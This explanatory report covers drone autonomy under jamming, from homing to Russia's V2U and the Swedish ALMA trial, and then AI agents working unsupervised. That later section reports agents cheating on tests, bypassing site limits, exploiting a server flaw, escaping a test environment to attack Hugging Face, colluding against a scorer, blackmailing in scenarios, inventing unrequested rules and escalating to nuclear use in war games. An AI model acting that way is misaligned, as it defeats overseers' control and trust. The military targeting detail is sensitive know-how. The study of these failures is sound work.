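Drones in a mesh network do not depend on one relay, because messages can take another route if one radio drops out. Drones that fly close together can also exchange messages through jamming that has cut them off from their operator. With the same transmitters as before, the signal received from a drone 100 metres away is ten times as strong as the jamming. TechSpot reported in 2025 that wreckage of the MS001, a Russian version of the Iranian-designed Shahed attack drone, included a radio modem for communication within a swarm.

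However, a message is less likely to get through a long chain of links. If it has to pass over four links in a row and each works 95% of the time, it gets through only about 81% of the time. Drones that can reach one another but not their operator may still share what they see and divide up the work, but the operator can't tell them to stop.

### Finding the way by camera

A drone that loses its link still has to determine its position. Satellite navigation signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so they are easy to jam. The drone can instead compare its camera's view with stored pictures of the ground. According to The Kyiv Independent, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, found such a system, called Susanin, on a recent version of Russia's Geran-4 attack drone. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026)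 reports a warning about the same technique from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian defence adviser.

Between matches with its stored map, the drone estimates its movement from how the ground shifts from one image to the next, and small errors add up. If the estimate is off by 2% of the distance flown, the drone will be 800 metres out after 40 kilometres. A good match removes the error, but the drone may not get one over snow, fog or a plain of identical fields, or in a town that shelling has flattened since the satellite took its picture.

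Height also matters, because a camera that follows small details on the ground loses them as it climbs. The American company Skydio told CSIS that its camera navigation originally worked only below 30 metres, and that it had raised the limit to 300. The Ukrainian company ZIR System reported a test flight of three miles that returned to its starting point without satellite navigation. That is much shorter than many attack missions, so the test gives little evidence of how errors would build up over 200 kilometres.

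### Homing on a target that a person chose

Many drones lose contact in the last few hundred metres, where the jammer is close and the ground blocks the signal. Automatic homing, which the Ukrainian military calls last-mile navigation, can then finish the attack without the pilot. The pilot first marks a vehicle on the video screen, and the software stores its appearance. In each new image, the software finds the best match near the vehicle's last position and steers the drone towards it.

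Homing differs from target selection because the software has to find the same object again in the next image, but doesn't have to work out whether it is a tank or a tractor. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* quotes a US defence directive that counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A drone that can only home on a vehicle its pilot has marked does not meet that definition, even if nobody can call it off afterwards.

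A drone can home in on a target without recognizing what it is. The software on Russia's Molniya, a cheap drone made of foam and plywood, follows a moving object that contrasts with the background and never classifies it, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. All mass-produced versions of the Molniya have this feature. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 of the far more expensive Lancet.

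Ukrainian front-line operators told CSIS that missions with small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by live video, usually succeed only 10% to 15% of the time, though highly skilled pilots manage 30% to 50%. CSIS puts the rate with automatic homing at 70% to 80%, and Kirichenko (2025) similarly reports a rise from 30–50% to around 80%.

These figures come from people's accounts of the war, so they are weaker evidence than a trial in which crews flew the same missions with and without homing. Crews may also have used the more expensive drones on the best targets. The success rate also depends on which flights are counted. If only half the drones get close enough to lock on, and 80% of those hit, the success rate is 80% of locks but 40% of launches.

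Even so, a large improvement is plausible. Pilots told CSIS that their video can lag by two or three seconds. A truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 to 50 metres in that time, so onboard guidance has an advantage even without jamming.

Homing helps only if the pilot can lock on before the link fails. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres. One Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). If a pilot can first lock on at 400 metres and the drone flies at 20 metres a second, the pilot has five seconds to do so before the drone enters a 300-metre jamming zone around the target. Another Ukrainian manufacturer complained that Russia placed its jammers along the front line, so drones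 lost contact soon after launch, before a target came into view.

Makers describe better performance. ZIR System says its module locks on from a kilometre away and hits targets moving at up to 64 kilometres an hour, and the makers of VGI-9, another Ukrainian homing system, claim up to 80. But the manufacturer who complained about the cameras had tested such drones for almost two years and called the technology "raw", saying it struggled with moving targets. In a video from January 2024, a Russian Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Software that follows a patch of the image can make this mistake when the background looks enough like the target.

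The technology has spread since then. Ukraine ordered 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million it contracted that year. By August 2026 many Ukrainian drones had a "target lock", according to Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment. In comments that the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN relayed from Business Insider, he said the lock also helps with Ukraine's Hornet drone, whose satellite aerial can lose contact in a steep dive. He added that people are still heavily involved in controlling every system on the battlefield.

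One person can also mark targets for several drones. Auterion, an American drone software company, says a single operator directed three armed drones at three separate targets in Florida on 13 January 2026 (*Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*, Inside Unmanned Systems). An operator who had to approve every target for twenty or a hundred drones would have much less time to look at each one.

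### Drones that look for their own targets

The V2U is the Russian drone most likely to have found and attacked targets in combat without an operator. It carries up to 3 kilograms of explosive and has a range of 40 to 60 kilometres, or more than 100 with a petrol engine. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that HUR examined captured V2Us and found a camera, an Nvidia AI processor, and a drive that could hold images of the terrain. HUR concluded that the drone can search for and select targets by itself.

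V2U drones that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had modems for the mobile phone network, so an operator could have been in contact with them. CSIS reports that those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external communication system. They could not receive instructions in flight, and Ukraine had no control signal to jam.

A missing modem shows that nobody approved the attack in flight, but it doesn't show how the drone picked its target. The drone may have searched widely, or it may have flown to a place its crew had chosen and attacked whatever looked most like a vehicle there. Calibre Defence also cautions that the drone's ability to tell targets apart depends on how well its makers trained the software.

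CSIS describes a case from May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in an AI incident database that draws on press reports, records injuries from V2U attacks on a market. If the account of the seven drones is right, the software both found the targets and made a grave error in attacking them. But the attack came months before the first V2Us without modems were found, so an operator may have been involved. Observers on the ground also cannot easily tell a drone that has left its planned route from one whose route led to the market.

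The V2Us apparently coordinate without radio. Their wings carry coloured markings, from which CSIS infers that the drones may use their cameras to recognise one another. When air defences hit one of the group, the others reportedly scatter and then regroup. Visual contact is hard to jam, but smoke or darkness could break it.

Engineers in Sweden tested target selection more openly in January 2026. The trial was part of ALMA, a programme led by the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors to develop a cheap loitering munition, a weapon that circles in search of a target before attacking. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, the drone searched for about 200 seconds, located several possible targets and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds.

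People had set the search limits and priorities beforehand. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, adds that the drone relied on a map drawn by a person, and that a standby pilot stayed connected to it throughout. The onboard software did not need the connection, but the trial did not show what the drone would have done if the pilot had been unable to stop a bad choice. Amir also notes that BAE's announcement does not mention the strike, and that weapons that pick targets are not new. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, searches an area for radar transmissions and dives on the source, but those transmissions make a radar far easier to identify than a parked truck.

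Scaleout Systems, the Swedish company that supplied the AI, describes how a similar system works in *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026). A small neural network labels the objects in each image. The software then estimates the distance to a vehicle by comparing its size in the picture with the approximate real size of that type of vehicle. Averaging over many images brought the estimated position to within 1 or 2 metres of the true one. A scoring formula then ranks the targets. If the drone loses sight of its chosen target, it flies to the target's last known position and looks again.

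A drone that looks for its target again may attack the wrong vehicle if the original has driven off and a similar one has parked nearby. Simple homing mostly avoids this problem. Scaleout says that heavy fog made detection harder for its models in one test, and that camouflage and unfamiliar surroundings will make a model less accurate over time if it isn't updated. It gives no figure for how often the system mistakes something else for a target.

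One successful demonstration cannot provide that figure either. A drone that attacks the wrong object one time in ten would pass a single trial 90% of the time. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, testers would need about 300 trials in a row without an error, in conditions like those of the war where they plan to use the drone.

Independent experts mostly think full autonomy is still some way off. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government now at CSIS, said the technology still falls short of its promise, Defense Daily reported. In *Defining Autonomy*, she and Matt Mande write that no one has fielded a drone that can take a goal and do everything else itself, from planning the route to choosing how to strike. They think Russia has come closest with the V2U. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a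 programmer in Ukraine's National Guard called the current stage "task-level autonomy".

Bondar's earlier study for CSIS calls the V2U fully autonomous, which is hard to reconcile with the later paper unless that paper defines "full autonomy" more strictly. The stricter definition is useful for judging how capable a drone is but less useful for judging how dangerous it is, because a drone that makes poor decisions without an operator can still attack a market.

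### Few false alarms, many wrong targets

A target-recognition system can classify nearly every object correctly and still attack mostly the wrong ones. Suppose a drone searches an area with 1,000 vehicles, five of which are missile launchers. If its software recognises 95% of launchers and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for launchers, it will identify about five launchers and ten other vehicles as targets.

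Suppose a drone that has lost contact with its operator scans 1,000 vehicles, five of which are launchers. If it detects 95% of launchers and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for launchers, it will flag an average of 4.75 launchers and 9.95 other vehicles. About two thirds of its alarms will therefore be false. If it attacks a flagged vehicle at random, it is about twice as likely to hit another vehicle, such as a farmer's lorry, as a launcher.

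In general, if a share *r* of the vehicles are real targets, the software recognises a share *s* of them, and it has a false-alarm rate of *f*, then

share of alarms that are correct = *sr* / [*sr* + *f*(1 − *r*)]

If 200 of the 1,000 vehicles in an area were launchers, the same software would raise 190 correct alarms and eight false ones, so about 96% of its alarms would be correct. A test range is more like this second area than the first, because testers put out targets for the drone to find. A high score on a test range can therefore be a very poor guide to how the drone would do on a busy road.

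To make 90% of the alarms correct in the area with five launchers, the engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,900. They can raise the software's confidence threshold for reporting a target, but it will then miss more real ones. If this cut the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 but caused the drone to miss 30% of the launchers, about 22% of the alarms would still be wrong.

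Checking a target again in later images from the same camera removes only some false detections. At 30 images a second, a 200-second search produces 6,000 images, so even one false detection per 1,000 images would give six. Software can discard brief detections by requiring a target to appear in many images in a row. But a lorry carrying a long pipe will look like a launcher in the next image too, so a photograph from another angle or a heat sensor would be a better check.

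The enemy can use decoys to cause more false alarms. If he puts out 20 wooden launchers and each fools the software half the time, they will add ten false alarms, and only about 19% of all alarms will be correct. Decoys also fool people, though a pilot may notice that a launcher has stood in the same field for a month without leaving any tracks.

Narrowing the search area is often the best remedy. A commander who knows that a wood contains launchers and no civilian traffic can restrict the drone to that wood, so that a larger share of the objects its software examines are real targets. The hand-drawn map in the Swedish trial could be used to set this boundary.

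Rules that depend on location work only if the drone's navigation is accurate. If its camera navigation is off by 2 kilometres, it may apply the rules for a wood to a nearby village. A defence expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that an error during a 200-kilometre flight without an operator could make a drone a threat to civilians or its own side. He therefore expects operators to keep guiding drones to the target area for some time.

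### When every drone makes the same mistake

Pilots make mistakes too, but usually not the same ones as each other. If each of 100 pilots independently has a 2% chance of attacking the wrong vehicle, two will do so on average, and the chance that ten or more will is about 1 in 30,000.

Now suppose 100 drones run the same software. It works perfectly on 98% of nights, but on the other 2% something about the conditions makes every drone mistake buses for troop carriers. The average is again two wrong attacks per night, but the chance of ten or more is now 1 in 50, because on a bad night all 100 drones attack wrongly. A commander who looked only at the average error rate would think the pilots and the drones were equally safe.

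Drones in a real fleet share some of their errors but not all, since each drone sees different things from a different angle. The shared errors come from the training pictures. Scaleout's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, said in TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* that a model trained in a desert will not work well in a city. If a fleet with such a model attacks a city, all its drones have the same gap in their training, so a vote among them on a target is little more reliable than one drone's classification.

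Scaleout's approach is to keep retraining the model that the drones use. Each unit trains it on what its own drones have seen, and the company's system combines the changes into one shared model that goes back to every unit. If one unit meets a new kind of camouflage, all the others' drones can learn to recognise it. But mislabelled pictures from one unit, or pictures planted by an enemy, could also make every unit's drones worse, and drones already out of contact cannot receive a corrected model.

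A force can limit the damage by giving its drones several models trained on different data, although models trained on similar pictures often make the same mistakes. It can also send ten drones first and check what they hit before launching the other ninety. During a blackout, though, the first ten cannot report, and a commander who needs all hundred to arrive together cannot wait for the results.

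Lost-link behaviour has the same weakness. The reconnect command that brought down one Russian drone worked on others with the same software until their makers changed it. Secret says a method can stop working overnight after the Russians reprogram their drones.

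## Whether an AI system keeps to its orders when nobody is watching

A drone's lost-link rule fails when something happens that its programmers did not foresee. More general AI systems, such as the language models that now write software and operate websites, might instead work from the commander's intent, as a good captain does.

Under the convoy orders, for example, a machine in the captain's place would have to understand that the fuel matters more than the timetable. When it found mines in the main channel, it would have to notice that its route no longer served the purpose. It would have to stay out of the neighbouring country's waters even if the quickest way round the mines ran through them, and stop if it could not tell whether a passage was permitted.

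Most of the public evidence on such behaviour comes from *agents*, models that use software tools to carry out office and web tasks by themselves. This is only indirect evidence about combat, because these agents are not under attack and their mistakes seldom kill anyone. But like the captain, they often cannot carry out an instruction as written and have nobody to ask.

### Lack of skill or the wrong aim

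A machine that enters the neighbour's waters may have misread the chart, or it may have read the chart correctly and crossed the border because it was trying to reach the island by any means. In the patrol model, the first fault adds to the machine's errors and the second to its preference gap. Training that makes a machine more capable tends to reduce the first fault, but it can make the second more dangerous, because a more capable machine can do more to pursue the wrong aim.

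Researchers can sometimes tell whether a model knowingly broke a rule by checking whether it mentioned the rule beforehand. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five leading models a set of cybersecurity tests and counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly banned. AISI did not prompt any model to cheat, but all five did, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

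Some of the models had evidently understood the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. The institute used another AI model to look for cheating, which may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher.

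The models' own accounts are less informative. When AISI asked them afterwards, they called their cheating wrong less than half the time. But a confession would not have proved much. Drew Breunig, a company founder cited in RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, points out that a model almost always apologises when a user questions it after a failed session, even if its decision was right.

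### Working round a restriction

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's model Claude took unintended actions on real websites. It exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits on its own web tool. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic calls most of this behaviour persistence, meaning that when Claude could not finish a task as given, it worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. Many of the cases began with an unclear or impossible task.

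When a university's public analysis tool returned an error in one test, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the university's server, ran commands there and completed the calculation. Its solution was skilful and served the immediate task, but the model ignored a limit that most people would have taken for granted.

Other cases look more like misunderstandings. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the last step of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. While working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, the same model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic thinks Claude was producing sample text and not trying to deceive anyone. A list of prohibitions will always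 have such gaps, but a delegate that understood the purpose of the exercise would not have needed a rule against submitting forms.

The police software marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic judged that all the cases had minimal real-world impact. But Claude sent the tip on 18 July and Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September, 72 days later, even though Anthropic had a full record of what the model did. A command centre that has lost contact has no such record until contact returns.

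Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations and is fixing or removing training environments that encourage Claude to get round restrictions. It also tested new measures for detecting and blocking such actions. They stopped all the reported cases, which is easier than stopping cases nobody has seen before.

A machine can also act wrongly because its briefing is false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. A delegate in a blackout faces a similar problem whenever its orders go out of date. It may fight on after a truce, as Onoda did, if it trusts its first briefing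 completely, but an enemy can talk it into surrendering if it abandons that briefing too easily.

Such serious cases seem to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of Claude's work and found no others as severe. However, the first stage of the search flagged only 9.2 million of those records, about 2%, for signs of internet access, so Claude probably could not have reached a real system in most of the rest.

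*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the research organisation METR, collects incidents from several developers and from METR's own tests. In 25 of them, an agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone. No agent in those 25 effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all.

Ordinary users report many milder problems. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 public complaints about agents. An AI model sorted them, and the largest category, "overeagerness", held 43%. About 3% described severe harm. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people seldom post about an agent that did as they asked.

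### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on a fixed set of ordinary tasks. The tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios cover 11 software environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a forbidden boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run, an agent ordered to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

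The 20 models cheated in between 0.8% of runs, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, and the older Claude Opus 5 in 14.1%. The plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best models is uncertain, though they clearly cheated less than the worst ones. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers but pays for the public ones itself.

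Even a low rate of cheating adds up over many tasks. If an agent has a 0.8% chance of cheating on each task, independently of the others, the chance that it cheats at least once in 100 tasks is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. At 4.1% per task, the chance is above 98%.

An average also may not show where the cheating happens. A model that cheats about 4% of the time might have a small risk of cheating on every task, or it might always cheat in one scenario out of 25 and never in the others. The second kind of fault is easier for testers to find and forbid.

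In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports Gray Swan's argument that such cheating signals larger problems where the stakes are higher. Gray Swan may be right, but a model could also take more care when its instructions mention lives than when they mention storage space, and tests on office tasks cannot settle which is true.

An enemy can also try to make a machine disobey by planting instructions in something it reads. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan's attackers got Google's Gemini 4 Argon to follow such instructions within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Gemini 4 models did best on this test but cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs on the other test, so a commander would have to test for each fault separately.

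### Keeping to rules that nobody gave

Agents can also be too cautious. In November 2026 users complained that Claude was sabotaging their long machine-learning projects. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied this, but said that during long tasks Claude sometimes makes up extra rules and keeps them after they stop serving the original request, according to Infobae's *Claude no sabotea el trabajo* (2026). Anthropic had seen the problem in its own work, and it advises users to ask Claude to review its rules and drop the ones it no longer needs.

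Nobody can ask a machine that is out of contact whether it is keeping to its orders. An autonomous ship carrying fuel to an island's power station that slowed down because of mines might keep to the same speed in open water and arrive after the station had run out.

A machine may also follow rules that its manufacturer added without telling its owner. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it limited some of the model's answers about language-model research to stop people using it to build other models. It did not tell users when the limits applied. Anthropic withdrew the hidden limits after two days, on 10 June 2026, and admitted that hiding them had been wrong. A commander who delegates to a machine needs to know about every such rule beforehand, because he may not be able to find out why the machine has stopped.

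### Teams in which nobody is responsible

Developers often divide a large task among several agents. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams achieved more of their business goals but followed ethical rules less closely. Agents given a narrow part of the job overlooked the limits on the whole task, and agents that behaved well failed to correct those that misbehaved.

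In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but they could not do both. Among the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and even a program that treated 27 of them and nobody else would have cost $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose which goal to give up.

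In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, a manager agent split it among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model. The team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 with two other models, 5 with Claude Opus 4.1 and 1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a danger to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished program on real data less often, so they discovered less often that it would miss dying patients. When they did discover this, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or pass it on. An agent that stays within its assigned task is following instructions, which is usually what its developers want.

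Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best single remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's work. A document from the manager setting out the safety requirements also helped. The table compares each arrangement with an ordinary team across all five models and shows how much of the improvement came from agents testing the program, finding harm and trying to fix it.

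| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, in percentage points | Share due to testing, finding and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (statistically uncertain) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 62% |

The document apparently worked in a different way, by making each programmer more cautious in its own part of the job. This may be why it added to the safety lead's effect.

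On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A developer therefore cannot predict how a model will behave in one team from how it behaved in another. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the gap on this task. All the models were versions of Claude, so other companies' models might respond differently.

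If one agent in a group of armed drones plans the route, another identifies vehicles and a third chooses weapons, none of them might be responsible for noticing that the whole group has strayed over a border. Commanders could give one agent that job and the authority to call off an attack. They would also need to name successors in case the enemy shot down that agent or jamming split the group.

Agents can also cooperate effectively on the wrong aim. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

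### How far training carries into new situations

A commander cannot rehearse every blackout, so a machine's training has to carry over to cases nobody foresaw, which it sometimes does. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* that they had trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on documents about how Claude should behave and why, and on stories of AI systems behaving well, also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test raised test scores but did not improve results on separate audits.

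A model that learns to cheat can also start to misbehave in other ways. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment with a model trained in real programming environments. After the model learned to cheat on its tasks, it began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do these things.

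Passing a known test can also create false confidence in an AI system. In earlier experiments, Claude threatened to blackmail people in invented scenarios. Anthropic traced this to internet stories about evil AI and now says it has removed the behaviour from newer models, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Yet in later case studies, Anthropic found agents altering records and hiding changes to code.

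Alignment training is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey, who works on understanding the inner workings of Anthropic's models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A navy that trained a machine only on minefields might similarly get one that handled mines perfectly but ignored a truce. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that teaching a machine the reasons for its limits is a partial remedy.

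### Language models in war games

War games are closer to military command than web forms are, although the weapons are imaginary. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries and found that several tended to escalate conflicts. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns.

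On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both models moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options between surrender and all-out nuclear war, and saw a description of each but no ranking. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew it was an accident.

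All three models were willing to use nuclear weapons, though large-scale nuclear attacks were rare. Threats led to escalation more often than compliance. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to give way or withdraw.

Deadlines changed the results. Claude won all its games against the other models without a time limit, but only a third with one. GPT-5.2's win rate rose from zero to 75%. Payne describes a model that seemed passive in open-ended games but was willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack when it would otherwise lose at the deadline. Commanders who put an expiry time in a machine's orders would want to know how it behaves just before they expire.

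Payne's games had no human players, so they cannot show whether people in the same roles would have been more restrained. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. Payne's summary is that the models were significantly more aggressive than people. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes the study's more cautious wording, that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and depend heavily on details of the scenario. Lamparth and colleagues also found considerable agreement between models and experts on the broad course of action.

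The setting may have encouraged aggression in Payne's games. Every game had a winner, 86% ended in a knockout, and one of the two leaders was supposed to tolerate risk. A model that plays such a leader boldly is arguably following its instructions. It may also treat the crisis as fiction, since its training text includes many thrillers. Lamparth and colleagues' comparison is fairer in this respect, because the experts also knew they were playing a game.

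Payne also ran all his games in English, and *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* raises the possibility that a model would show more restraint in a language with different cultural associations. The models are no longer the best available, and each played only 12 games against the others. Payne thinks such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against what they know about human reasoning.

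The effect of deadlines is harder to dismiss than the overall level of aggression, because it is measured by comparing each model with itself. The exact percentages come from only a handful of games, but anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have badly misjudged it.

### Captains and machines as delegates

A machine has some advantages over a captain. It does not get tired during a long blackout or hold back for fear of dying, and it has no career to advance by exceeding its orders. Headquarters can give every copy the same briefing, and copies that see the same things will tend to make the same choices, which helps when they cannot exchange messages. Headquarters can also test a machine in thousands of simulated blackouts before trusting it in a real one.

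But a machine without private ambition may still have different goals from its commander. Training may have left it with a strong tendency to finish its task, as Claude's persistence suggests. Navies have centuries of experience with greed and fear, but far less with faults of this kind. The Royal Navy's punishments and rewards would not transfer well to machines either. Byng's execution frightened other captains into fighting harder, and captains needed their pensions, but no machine has yet needed an income. A machine's makers can retrain it and all its copies at once, but only after someone has noticed the fault.

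Machines that run the same program also share its flaws. An enemy who finds a message that misleads one machine may be able to mislead the whole fleet, whereas bribing a captain gains only one ship.

A machine's rare but serious failures can outweigh its better performance the rest of the time. In the earlier patrol example, an uncrewed boat with improved sensors had an average loss of 250 and a break-even delay of five hours, compared with ten for the captain. If the boat pursues some other aim on 0.8% of patrols and ends up 300 kilometres from where it should be, its average loss becomes 0.992 × 250 + 0.008 × 300², or 968, and its break-even delay rises to more than 19 hours. (The 0.8% is Gray Swan's lowest cheating rate, which comes from office tasks and is only illustrative here.) Headquarters should then hand authority to the captain first, unless she goes just as badly wrong about as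 often.

Making such failures ten times rarer would cut the boat's break-even delay to about six and a half hours. A separate device that kept the boat within 60 kilometres of where it should be would cut it slightly further, to about five and a half hours, without changing the boat's aims. However, the boat could still fire on a neutral ship inside that area.

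## Rules for weapons that cannot be called back

If an uncrewed boat fires on a neutral ship while out of contact, someone sent it to sea able to fire without human approval. Governments have written rules about when their forces may deploy such weapons. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the United States was the first country to publish a detailed policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012.

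### The clause on lost communications

The original 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* divided weapons by who picks the target. A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon can select its own.

The directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from selecting and engaging targets during a communications failure or degradation unless an authorised operator had already selected them. A drone that lost contact with its operator could therefore finish its attack on a tank he had marked, but could not choose another if the first had driven off. A longer blackout gave the drone no more authority under this clause, though it may give a captain more.

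The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 text, omits the clause and mentions jamming and degraded communications only in a list of possible causes of weapon failure. Much of the old rule survives indirectly, because a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from a special review by senior officials only if it has no intended autonomous mode. A drone designed to start choosing targets when its link fails would therefore need the review.

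The new wording is still weaker because it depends on what the makers intend. Suppose a drone's communications are jammed and a software fault causes it to attack vehicles that nobody selected. The drone's design would have violated the 2012 clause. Under the 2023 text, the attack is a failure, and the department has to reduce the risk of such failures to "acceptable levels".

Another change in 2023 affects weapons that a human supervises and can stop. Some of these can skip the senior review if they only defend against attack and only fire at equipment, not people. The 2012 directive also required them to be on the crewed base or vehicle they defended. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that this kept people close enough to shut the weapon down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 text drops this requirement,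 so a supervised weapon may now defend an uncrewed ship while its supervisor monitors it remotely by radio.

The supervisor must be able to stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, even if the weapon fails. Since degraded communications can cause a failure, the definitions together seem to require such a ship to stop firing by itself if it loses its communications link. But the directive never states this explicitly.

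### A different test for autonomous weapons

The US military has no general ban on autonomous weapons and no rule that a human must be in the loop, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* stressed before the policy's 2023 revision. The policy requires that a weapon's design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can exercise that judgment entirely before launch, when they choose the area, the time and the kind of target, so an autonomous weapon that loses its link does not automatically fail this requirement.

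American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances. Human Rights Watch objects that neither version of the directive explains what level is appropriate or who decides.

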